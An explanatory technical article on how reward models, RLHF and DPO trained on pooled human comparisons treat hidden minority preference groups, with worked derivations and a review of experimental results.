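# Finding groups with different preferences in unlabelled feedback, and what happens to minorities when everyone's feedback is pooled

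## What are preference data, preference training and hidden groups?

To tune a language model on human judgements, developers ask people to read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, then train the model to produce more answers like those picked. The standard methods treat all these people as if they had the same preferences. When they don't, it matters what the model learns from people with less common preferences, and whether anyone can identify them when the data has no group labels.

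Suppose a hundred people judge a chatbot's answers. Eighty like warm, long answers and twenty like short ones. Nobody asked them about this beforehand, and the developer's file records only who chose which answer. The only sign of the twenty in the file is that their choices often differ from those of the other eighty.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A comparison is one person's choice of the better of two answers to a prompt. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected a large set of them. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at every turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The crowdworkers also rated how strong each preference was, but the researchers used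 these ratings only to discard the weakest preferences and gave all the remaining comparisons equal weight. The researchers' own choices agreed with the crowdworkers' only about 63 per cent of the time.

Turning such choices into a training signal takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a single number for how good the answer is, and that the probability of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 is

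P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Here y₁ ≻ y₂ means that the person chooses answer 1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. If the two rewards are equal, each answer is chosen half the time. The answer with the higher reward is chosen 73 per cent of the time if the gap is 1, and 88 per cent if it is 2. Only the gap matters, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The model also rules out circular preferences, in which people tend to choose A over B, B over C and yet C over A. People have such cycles, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, so the model is an approximation even for a population with no groups in it.

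A reward model is a model fitted to comparisons that gives each answer a score. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding one output layer that produces a single number. Write y⁺ for the answer that the person chose and y⁻ for the other. Training then minimises

loss = − average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

which is the same as making the observed choices as probable as possible. A comparison that the reward model orders correctly with a gap of 2 adds 0.13 to the sum, and one that it orders wrongly by the same gap adds 2.13. Where many people judge the same pair and 74 per cent of them choose the long answer, the loss for that pair is lowest at a gap of log(0.74/0.26), about 1.05, because there the predicted probability is 74 per cent too.

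### From rewards to a trained language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model and then trains the language model to score well on it without straying far from a reference model, normally the same language model as it stood before this stage. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the trained model gives to answer y, and π₀(y | x) for the reference model's probability. The training maximises

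average reward of the answers − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is a penalty, weighted by the regularisation strength β. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained model's answers, and it is zero when the two models are identical. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

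This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the trained model's probability is proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward/β). Suppose that the reference model gives two answers equal probability and that their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1 the trained model produces the better answer 73 per cent of the time, the same figure as the Bradley-Terry choice probability. With β = 0.5 the odds rise from 2.7 to 1 to 7.4 to 1, which is 88 per cent, and with β = 0.1 they are about 22,000 to 1. Halving β squares the odds. The formula describes the optimum, and actual training only approximates it, since nobody can compute Z(x) cheaply over all possible answers.

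Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons with no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues obtained it by reading the exact solution backwards. Rearranged, it gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between their rewards. This leaves the loss from the previous section, with β log(π/π₀) in place of the reward. Minimising it raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, with the strongest effect from comparisons that the model currently orders wrongly. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory, but their results can differ in practice. Raheja and Pochhi observe that the penalty in DPO holds only at the optimum and does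 not constrain the model before it gets there, which they say is why DPO overfits more easily.

RLHF and DPO both fit one reward, explicit or implied, to everybody. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces this practice to control engineering, the field that supplied the optimisation methods. An engineer who wants a machine to use as little energy as possible has one objective, and a single reward function expresses it well. Reward models for language inherited that form, although their data comes from many crowdworkers whose wishes may conflict. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) also notes that RLHF and DPO often assume everyone has the same preferences.

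### Hidden groups and mixture models

A single Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement between people as noise, which arises when the reward gap between two options is small enough for chance to decide. But people may also disagree because they want different things, and a model could use the structure in that disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, argues for keeping each person's labels because they allow reward models to represent several tastes, whereas averaging the labels leaves one number.

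A hidden group is a set of people who share preferences and whose membership is not in the data. Its group share, η, is the fraction of people who belong to it. A mixture model assumes that each person belongs to one of K hidden groups, each with its own reward function. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, speak of "user types" in the same sense, and Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, treat the sub-population as a hidden variable. If group k has share ηₖ and reward rₖ, the probability that a randomly drawn person chooses answer 1 is the share-weighted sum of the groups' probabilities:

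P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = η₁ σ(r₁(x, y₁) − r₁(x, y₂)) + … + η_K σ(r_K(x, y₁) − r_K(x, y₂)).

The hundred judges can serve as an example. Let there be a long, a medium and a short answer, and let each group follow its own Bradley-Terry model with these illustrative probabilities:

| Choice | The 80 who like long answers | The 20 who like short answers | All 100 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long over medium | 75% | 25% | 65% |
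| Medium over short | 75% | 25% | 65% |
| Long over short | 90% | 10% | 74% |

In a Bradley-Terry model, the odds multiply along a chain. The eighty prefer long to medium at 3 to 1 and medium to short at 3 to 1, so they prefer long to short at 9 to 1, the 90 per cent in the table. The last column does not follow this rule. Its first two rows each have odds of 1.86 to 1, and multiplying them predicts that 77.5 per cent choose long over short, but the true figure is 74 per cent. No single reward function reproduces all three numbers. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, one Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of such models. Pooled training, which fits one reward model or one language model to everyone's comparisons together, therefore necessarily produces a compromise between the groups.

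### Anonymous, person-linked and labelled data

Whether anyone can undo the mixing depends on what the file holds besides the choices. In anonymous data, each row has a prompt, two answers and a choice, and nothing connects one row with another. Suppose 74 per cent of the choices in such a file favour the long answer over the short one. The hundred judges would produce that figure, but so would a hundred identical people who each choose the long answer 74 per cent of the time.

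Now suppose every row carries an anonymous identifier for the person who made it, and each person judges two pairs of this sort. Among the identical people, 55 per cent choose the long answer both times (0.74 × 0.74). In the mixed population, 65 per cent do (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1), because somebody who chose the long answer once probably belongs to the eighty who tend to prefer long answers and will choose it again. Finding groups without labels normally requires data that links each person's comparisons, because the groups show up as consistency in individual people's choices. For the same reason, expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternately estimates who belongs to which group and refits each group's model, usually works on all of a person's comparisons at once.

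Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can learn from anonymous data how answers rank by their average reward across people. In the example of the hundred judges, the long answer is chosen 74 per cent of the time and has the higher average reward. But the same 74 per cent would arise if eighty people chose the long answer 92.5 per cent of the time and the other twenty chose it once in 100,000 times. The short answer would then have the higher average reward, because the twenty dislike the long one so intensely. With pairs of comparisons from the same person, Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much rewards vary between people and partly correct DPO for that variation. They leave open the possibility that groups could be found in anonymous data under further assumptions.

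Public datasets differ in whether they show which judgements came from the same person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic's dataset as 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, with no way to separate one person's from another's. HelpSteer2 at first gave only the mean score of five annotators for each answer, but its makers later released the individual scores. PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) attaches a pseudonymous identifier to every rating by its 1,500 participants. Zhang and colleagues' own dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 judgements from 3,603 people, with a median of 67 per person, compared with 19 in PRISM. Each judgement in Community Alignment is a choice among four answers, while PRISM's participants scored up to four answers on a scale, so researchers who want pairwise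 comparisons have to derive them.

Identifiers don't help if the answers being compared don't differ in ways people care about. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that mentions faith and others a secular one, but if the model offers two secular replies, the choice between them doesn't show which kind a person prefers.

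Labelled data also include each person's group, so a developer can fit a separate reward model to each group without having to search for the groups. PRISM allows this for age, gender, ethnicity, religion and several other traits, because it links every identifier to a detailed profile. The labels help only if they match differences in preference. Records of everyone's age and religion, for example, do not by themselves show who likes short answers.

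### What "minority" can mean

In research on pooled training, "minority" can refer to people, comparisons or demographic categories. In the opening example, the twenty who like short answers are a minority of people, with a group share of 0.2, but they may still supply most of the comparisons. If each of them judges 100 pairs while each of the other eighty judges 10, they supply 2,000 of the 2,800 comparisons, or 71 per cent. The reward-model loss gives each comparison the same weight, regardless of who made it, so pooled training would treat the twenty as the larger group. The group shares in the mixture formula match the shares of comparisons only when everyone contributes the same number.

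Such imbalance is fairly common in practice. Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80 per cent of the data, so the comparisons mostly reflected their preferences. If the 115 people that Zhang and colleagues count were the whole pool, those 20 made up about a sixth of it.

A demographic minority is defined by ethnicity, religion, age or a similar trait, and its members may not agree about chatbot answers. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and scored their choices on two scales, from traditional to secular and from concern with security to self-expression. In every country, each of the four combinations contained a substantial share of people, so nationality alone is a weak predictor of which answer a person will choose. Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their work with differences of race,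 age and gender, but in their film-review example the majority wants positive sentiment and the minority wants concise text.

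## What does fitting one model to everyone's comparisons do to a minority?

Pooled training averages the groups' choice probabilities. This can put a minority at a disadvantage, though under some conditions the minority's preference prevails. Much of the minority's loss occurs only later, when the language model is trained on the pooled reward.

### Where the pooled loss has its minimum

Take one prompt with two answers, and let pₖ be the probability that a member of group k chooses answer 1. If everyone contributes equally many comparisons, answer 1 wins a fraction

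p̄ = η₁p₁ + … + η_K p_K

of them. A reward model that predicts probability q for answer 1 then has an average loss of

L(q) = −p̄ log q − (1 − p̄) log(1 − q).

The groups enter this formula only through p̄. The derivative, −p̄/q + (1 − p̄)/(1 − q), is zero at q = p̄ and nowhere else, and the loss rises on either side. The best prediction is therefore the share-weighted average of the groups' choice probabilities, and the best reward gap is log(p̄/(1 − p̄)). Chakraborty and colleagues reach the same result through the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The average divergence between the groups' choices and the model's predictions splits into two parts:

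Σ ηₖ KL(pₖ ‖ q) = Σ ηₖ KL(pₖ ‖ p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ q).

The first term on the right measures how far the groups are from their average, and it does not depend on q. The second term is zero when q = p̄.

The derivation assumes that the reward model can match every pair separately. With three or more answers it usually can't, so the fit is a compromise between pairs, which the Borda result below describes.

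### Amplification

Suppose again that the hundred judges choose between the long answer (answer 1) and the short one. The eighty in the majority choose the long answer with probability 0.9 and the twenty in the minority with probability 0.1, which gives the same pooled probability of 0.74 and reward gap of 1.05 as before. The majority alone would have produced a gap of 2.20, so the minority still clearly affects the reward model.

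How much of that trace survives depends on the regularisation strength β. From a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, RLHF with β = 1 produces answer 1 in 74 per cent of cases, the same as its share of the choices. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of answer 1 are exp(10.5), or about 35,000 to 1. The reward model is the same in both cases, so the minority's preference is lost in the policy step, not in the reward fit. Even with a minority share of 40 per cent, where the pooled probability of answer 1 is only 0.58, β = 0.1 produces odds of 25 to 1 in its favour.

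### Dilution

The two groups in Chakraborty and colleagues' film-review example do not want opposite things. Those who want positive reviews don't mind the length, and those who want short ones don't mind the tone. Suppose each group chooses what it wants 90 per cent of the time and tosses a coin when the two reviews don't differ in the feature it cares about:

| Choice | The 80% who want positive reviews | The 20% who want short reviews | Everyone |
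|---|---|---|---|
| Positive over negative, same length | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Short over long, same tone | 50% | 90% | 58% |
| Positive and short over negative and long | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Positive and long over negative and short | 90% | 10% | 74% |

If the data contain every pairing of the four kinds of review equally often, the best single reward function adds about 1.54 for a positive tone, which the majority prefers, and 0.41 for brevity, which the minority prefers. A reward function fitted to either group alone would add 2.20 for that group's feature. Pooling therefore reduces the majority's feature to 70 per cent of that weight and the minority's to 19 per cent.

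The fitted model gives less weight to shortness, the minority's feature, but the weight still has the right sign, so a small β helps the minority here. If the reference model produces short and long reviews equally often, then among equally positive reviews, β = 1 gives 60 per cent short ones, and β = 0.1 gives about 60 short reviews for every long one. This depends on the reference model producing reviews that are both positive and short. If it hardly ever does, the choice is between positive long reviews and negative short ones, and the majority's feature outweighs the minority's.

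### Lost intensity, and minorities that win

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their comparisons record which answer they prefer but not how much the choice matters to them. Training on this feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly improves its answers for most users but badly harms the students who need the money.

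Under the Bradley-Terry model, people with a large reward gap between two answers choose more consistently, so strong preferences do affect the pooled result, but only weakly. Suppose the 80 per cent choose answer 1 with probability 0.65 and the 20 per cent choose it with probability 0.01. The pooled probability is 0.522, so the pooled reward is slightly higher for answer 1. The groups' own reward gaps are 0.62 in favour of answer 1 and 4.60 in favour of answer 2, and their weighted mean is 0.42 in favour of answer 2. A developer who wanted the highest average reward would therefore choose answer 2, but pooled training favours answer 1.

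A minority's preference can also override the majority's. If the majority prefers answer 1 with probability 0.55 and the minority prefers it with probability 0.05, the pooled probability is 0.45, so answer 2 gets the higher reward even though four people in five lean towards answer 1. With β = 0.1, the language model produces answer 2 about 88 per cent of the time.

| Majority's probability of choosing answer 1 | Minority's probability | Pooled probability | Mean reward gap | Head count favours | Pooled reward favours | Mean reward favours |
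|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.74 | +1.32 | Answer 1 | Answer 1 | Answer 1 |
| 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.522 | −0.42 | Answer 1 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.43 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 2 |

Pooling therefore averages the groups' choice probabilities rather than taking a majority vote, and stronger feelings count only as far as they move a group's probability closer to 0 or 1. If the minority in the second row chose answer 1 once in 10,000 times instead of once in 100, the pooled probability would fall by only 0.002, while the mean reward gap would fall by 0.92. However much a minority of 20 per cent cares, it can prevail only if the majority's probability of choosing its own preferred answer is below 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. For a minority of 5 per cent the limit is about 0.526, so it can prevail only when the majority is close to indifferent.

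Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the same saturation for many answers at once. They assume that each person has a taste vector, which lists how much they value each feature of an answer, and that the feature differences between the two answers in a pair follow a normal distribution. The vector fitted to everyone's comparisons then points in the same direction as a weighted mean of the taste vectors. Each person's weight in that mean is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is their probability of choosing the first answer. p(1 − p) is 0.25 when someone is undecided and 0.09 when they choose one answer 90% of the time, so people with firm preferences get less weight.

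Under a normal distribution, the people who care most keep a bounded influence on the fitted model. Some pairs always differ so little that even a very decided person hesitates, so that person's weight shrinks only in inverse proportion to the length of their taste vector, and weight times vector levels off at a fixed size. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that these people are ignored in the limit.

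Saturation also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the third row of the table, the majority could reverse the outcome by always choosing answer 1, which would raise the pooled probability from 0.45 to 0.81.

All of this assumes that choice probabilities measure how strongly people feel. But a group probability of 0.65 could just as well come from a group in which 65% of people always choose answer 1 and 35% always choose answer 2. If everyone chose without noise, the pooled probability for a pair would be the share of people who prefer answer 1, and a minority could not win.

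### Lower bounds on the minority's loss

Chakraborty and colleagues turn the averaging argument into a guarantee that some group must lose. They assume that rewards are linear, r(x, y) = φ · ψ(x, y), where ψ is a vector of features no longer than D and φ is a vector of weights. Let φ̄ be the pooled weights and φᵤ those of group u. Their Lemma 1 is

‖φ̄ − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε(1 − ηᵤ)/(4D),

with ε = TV(pᵤ, pⱼ) − max over k ≠ u of TV(pₖ, pⱼ).

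TV is the total variation distance, which for a single pair of answers is the difference between two groups' choice probabilities, and j is another group used for comparison. The proof starts from the triangle inequality, which implies that the distance from u to the pooled average is at least the distance from u to j minus the distance from j to the average. The distance from j to the average is at most the share-weighted mean of all groups' distances from j. Collecting terms gives ε(1 − ηᵤ), and the constant 4D converts a difference in probabilities into a difference in weights.

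The lemma is informative only if ε is positive. With two groups, ε is positive exactly when they differ, because j is the only group other than u and its distance from itself is zero. In the amplification example ε is 0.8, and the bound on the distance in probabilities is exact. The minority is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 away from the pooled probability, and the majority is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 away. The lemma covers both groups, and their losses differ only because of the factor 1 − ηᵤ.

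With three groups, ε is positive only if u is farther from j than the third group is. Suppose the groups choose answer 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Each outer group has an ε of 0.4 when j is the other outer group. The middle group has an ε of −0.4 whichever outer group is j, so the lemma gives no guarantee for it. This is appropriate, because if the outer groups are equally large, the pooled probability is 0.5 and the middle group loses nothing, however small it is.

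But the guarantee can also vanish for groups that lose a lot. Suppose 80 per cent of people choose answer 1 with probability 0.9, and two separate groups of 10 per cent each choose it with probability 0.1. Both groups are 0.64 away from the pooled probability, yet ε is zero for each because neither is farther from the majority than the other. Chakraborty and colleagues exclude such ties by assuming that one group is farther away than all the others, and in the proof they define "minority" by this distance, not by size. A positive ε is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a loss. The lemma also assumes that the pooled probabilities follow some Bradley-Terry model, which Shirali and colleagues show is false in general.

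Theorem 1 carries the bound over to the trained language model. The alignment gap is how much better group u's own best model scores than the pooled model, counting the group's reward minus the regularisation penalty. The theorem as printed is

alignment gap ≥ λ/(64β²L) × ε(1 − ηᵤ)/D²,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features and L is one over the smallest probability that the models give to any answer. The proof contains a slip. It arrives at the square of the difference in weights and then inserts the bound from Lemma 1 without squaring it. The argument would support ε²(1 − ηᵤ)² at this point, which is smaller because ε(1 − ηᵤ) is below 1. For two groups that differ by 0.1, with a minority share of 0.2, the factor is 0.0064 instead of 0.08. The qualitative conclusion that a distinct group loses something doesn't depend on this, since the square of a positive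 number is positive.

For two answers, the gap is exactly β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the pooled model to the group's own best model. In the amplification example with β = 1, the minority loses 1.16 units of reward and the majority loses 0.10. With β = 0.1, the minority loses 2.20, its entire reward gap between the two answers, and the majority loses almost nothing. The minority's loss can't exceed 2.20 here, even though the factor 1/β² in the theorem grows without limit as β falls. The bound becomes weak at small β because L grows very large as one answer's probability approaches zero.

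### More than two answers: the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a term borrowed from a voting rule. Here it means the average probability that people choose an answer over the alternatives. The result assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any score to any answer.

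The proof follows from the minimum of the loss. Raising or lowering the reward of answer a must not reduce the loss any further, and this requires that

average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a ≻ b).

The right-hand side is the Borda count of a. The left-hand side is the average win probability that the reward model predicts, and it rises with r(a), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. Shirali and colleagues show that the same holds for DPO, whose implied reward is β log(π/π₀). DPO therefore ranks answers by how much training raises their probability relative to the reference model. An answer that the reference model rarely gives can have the highest Borda count and still be rare after training.

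When everyone has the same preferences, the Borda count and the true reward give the same order. When preferences differ, the two orders can differ, and the Borda count may rank first a compromise that no group particularly wants. Shirali and colleagues give the example of three equally large groups judging summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third mildly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries each have a mean reward of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, yet medium has the highest Borda count. Medium wins only 50.3 per cent of comparisons against either of the other lengths, so β would have to be very small for the trained model to produce mostly medium summaries.

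The ranking also depends on which answers the developer asks people to compare. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups give answer 1 rewards of 6 and 3, and answer 2 rewards of 1 and 9. Answer 2 has the higher mean reward and narrowly wins the direct comparison. Adding a third answer, with a reward of 2 for both groups, reverses this order even though it is neither group's favourite. The first group prefers the third answer to answer 2, so answer 2 loses many comparisons, while answer 1 beats the third answer in both groups. The Borda counts become 0.62 for answer 1 and 0.55 for answer 2, and more data of the same kind would not correct the reversal.

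To see how often this could matter, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and estimated rewards for the options from people's responses. For 306 questions, about 20 per cent, changing how often each option appears in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could alter the winner. The options were survey responses, not chatbot answers, and the comparisons were simulated from the estimated rewards. Still, the results suggest that the effect is not limited to invented examples. How well a minority's preferences fare in a pooled model can depend on which alternatives happened to be in the comparison data.

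### Why a better loss function cannot recover the average reward

In general, changing the loss function cannot recover the lost intensity from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with the first version of this result, which covers two answers and two groups whose members choose without noise. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended it to Bradley-Terry choices, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous relation between rewards and choice probabilities.

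One of their proofs works by mixing any given population with indifferent people. If everyone has a reward gap of 1 in favour of answer 1, they choose it 73 per cent of the time. Replacing nine tenths of them with people who don't care, and multiplying the reward gap of the rest by ten, keeps the mean gap at 1, but answer 1 now wins only 55 per cent of comparisons. With 99 per cent indifferent people and a gap of 100 among the rest, it wins 50.5 per cent. Continuing in this way brings the data arbitrarily close to coin tosses without changing the mean reward.

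The same construction works for a population in which the mean favours answer 2, and its data approach the same coin tosses from the other side of 50%. No number of comparisons that depends only on the mean rewards can therefore guarantee that a method ranks answers correctly by mean reward. Whatever the number, both populations can be diluted until they give practically the same data, and the method can then do no better than guess.

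The proof relies on some people having arbitrarily strong preferences, and some of what it rules out becomes possible under further assumptions. Aouad and colleagues assume that individual rewards are distributed symmetrically around the mean, so the answer with the higher mean reward also wins more than half of the comparisons. They propose a loss that counts only whether the model orders each pair correctly. In simulations with artificial personas modelled on real users, this loss reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent, although the simulations did not impose symmetry. The guarantee does not cover the two-group case in which a small minority with strong preferences is outvoted, because a population split 80 to 20, for example, is not symmetric.

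### How bad the average can get

If preferences have limited strength, losing information about that strength can do only limited damage. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this damage by distortion, the ratio of the best average utility any permitted model could achieve to the average utility a training method delivers, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that for some population the method delivers half of what was possible. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses answer 1 over answer 2 with probability σ(s × difference in utility), where s is how sharply people's choices respond to utility.

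If every person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s))/(1 − exp(−s)).

This is about 2.5 at s = 5 and about 5 at s = 10. As s approaches zero it falls to 1, which means no loss, because the logistic function is nearly straight for small gaps and averaging probabilities amounts to averaging utilities. For larger gaps the curve flattens, so the averaged probabilities lose information about how strong each preference is.

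Methods differ in how close they come to this limit. With no penalty for moving away from the reference model, RLHF has a distortion of at least about s and at most of the order of s². If the trained model must stay within a fixed distance of the reference model, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially in s, and it has no upper limit if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently. DPO behaves the same way in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model whose answers no other permitted model's answers would beat on average, has a distortion of about s/2 in all these settings. For large s, no method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per person.

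These are worst cases over all possible populations. They concern average utility, so a method could have low distortion and still treat a small group badly. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population lowers the average by at most 0.02, even if it loses all its utility.

### Preference collapse and matching regularisation

Amplification has a more direct remedy, because it arises after the reward model is finished. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call its extreme form preference collapse, in which the trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. In their simplest case, 51 per cent of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2. A perfect reward model would give answer 1 a reward only 0.04 higher, yet a language model that maximises reward without regularisation would always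 produce it. With the usual penalty for departing from the reference model, and a reference model that produces both answers equally often, answer 1 appears 60 per cent of the time when the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1 and 98 per cent when it is 0.01.

The penalty also carries over the reference model's bias towards some answers. If the reference model already produces answer 1 nine times out of ten, the 74 per cent in the amplification example becomes 96 per cent even at β = 1, because the reference odds multiply the reward odds. Xiao and colleagues stress that this bias remains when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, and show that other standard measures of distance from the reference model do not remove it. Stopping training early can reduce the problem, but training still moves towards a biased optimum.

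They therefore looked for a regulariser whose optimum reproduces the choice probabilities that the reward model implies. Apart from terms that make little difference, the only solution is −log π(y | x), whose average is the entropy of the model's answers. Training then maximises

average of [r(x, y) − log π(y | x)],

and the optimum is π(y | x) = exp(r(x, y))/Σ exp(r(x, y′)), with the sum over all possible answers y′. For two answers this is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, so a pooled probability of 74 per cent yields answer 1 in 74 per cent of cases. Mathematically it is the usual objective with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every possible answer the same probability. Taken literally, this would also encourage gibberish, so the version that Xiao and colleagues trained applies to responses that resemble natural language.

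They tested it on two language models and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model and the distribution implied by the reward model. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These figures measure closeness to the reward model, not to any group's preferences, so we can't tell from them whether a minority was better served. If the reward model has diluted a minority's wishes or lost their intensity, the matched language model reproduces that too. In the lost-intensity example, 52 per cent of its responses would be the answer that the minority detests.

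Whether matching is desirable depends on how the model is used. Xiao and colleagues mention a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a model that gives only the favourite would mislead it. Someone who just wants an answer gains less from matching, because the model draws from the same mix for everybody. In the amplification example, the minority would get the answer it dislikes 74 per cent of the time, and the majority would get the one it dislikes 26 per cent of the time. Compared with always giving answer 1, each member of the minority gains 0.57 units of reward on average and each member of the majority loses the same amount, so the average over everyone falls by 0.34.

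## How much do minorities lose in experiments?

Measured losses for minorities range from nothing detectable to about 50 percentage points of accuracy. The large losses come from experiments with simulated people whom researchers gave opposing tastes. Measurements on real annotators, most of which date from 2025 and 2026, have found much smaller losses.

Accuracy here is the share of a group's held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the person's chosen answer higher, so random guessing would get 50 per cent. Some people's choices are harder to predict than others', so low accuracy for a minority does not prove that pooling caused it. A fairer test compares the pooled model with one tuned on the minority's own comparisons, but few experiments do this.

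### Simulated people with opposing tastes

The best-known early evidence comes from a 2024 experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of human judges. The groups had opposing written instructions about which kind of answer to prefer. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The researchers varied the ratio of the two groups in the training data and fitted a single reward model to each mixture.

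| Majority : minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Plain mean | Mean weighted by group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

The "total" accuracy in the published table is the plain mean of the two groups' accuracies, so it counts the minority as half the population at every ratio. The last column weights the groups by their real shares and is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1. A developer who monitored only average accuracy across users would not notice that the minority had lost 28 points.

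Minority accuracy is already below chance at 2:1, so the reward model gives the higher reward to the answer that the minority rejects more than half the time. This happens when two groups want opposite things and the model fits the larger one. Neglect alone can't cause it, because a model that had learnt nothing about the minority would still order half of the minority's comparisons correctly. Opposed preferences also explain why most of the fall comes between 1:1 and 2:1. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, and when tastes are directly opposed and similarly strong, even a small majority determines that. Moving from 2:1 to 10:1 widens the reward gaps but reverses few orderings.

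Between 1:1 and 10:1 in the table, the majority gains 0.048 and the minority loses 0.284. Direct opposition can't explain all of that loss, because if both groups judged the same pairs, any gain for the majority on a disputed pair would be an equal loss for the minority. Chance may explain some of the rest, since each group has ten test users and the table gives no margins of error.

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a language model, Tulu2-7B, on the pooled rewards for three pairs of opposing tastes, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. Averaged over the three pairs, the minority preferred the trained model's answers 52.9 per cent of the time at 1:1 and 45.4 per cent at 10:1, while the majority's figure stayed at 55 per cent. At 10:1, training therefore made the model slightly worse for the minority than the original. A win rate from 50 prompts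 has a standard error of about 7 points, so the fall in any one pair is weak evidence, although all three pairs show it.

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) used two simulated populations to test how well a model tuned to the minority would do, which none of the results above show. They trained a reward model on everyone's comparisons and then continued training it on the minority's comparisons only. In the first population, Personal-LLM, existing reward models and blends of them stand in for users, and the minority is the 15 per cent of users whose preferences have the least support among the rest. In the second, DSP, they gave every user one of five preference types. Two types, held by 60 and 25 per cent of users, form the majority, and three types held by 5 per cent each form the minority.

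| Accuracy | Personal-LLM | DSP |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model on the majority | 87.9% | 78.8% |
| Pooled model on the minority | 56.7% | 31.5% |
| Minority-tuned model on the minority | 86.7% | 82.7% |
| Minority-tuned model on the majority | 74.5% | 49.4% |

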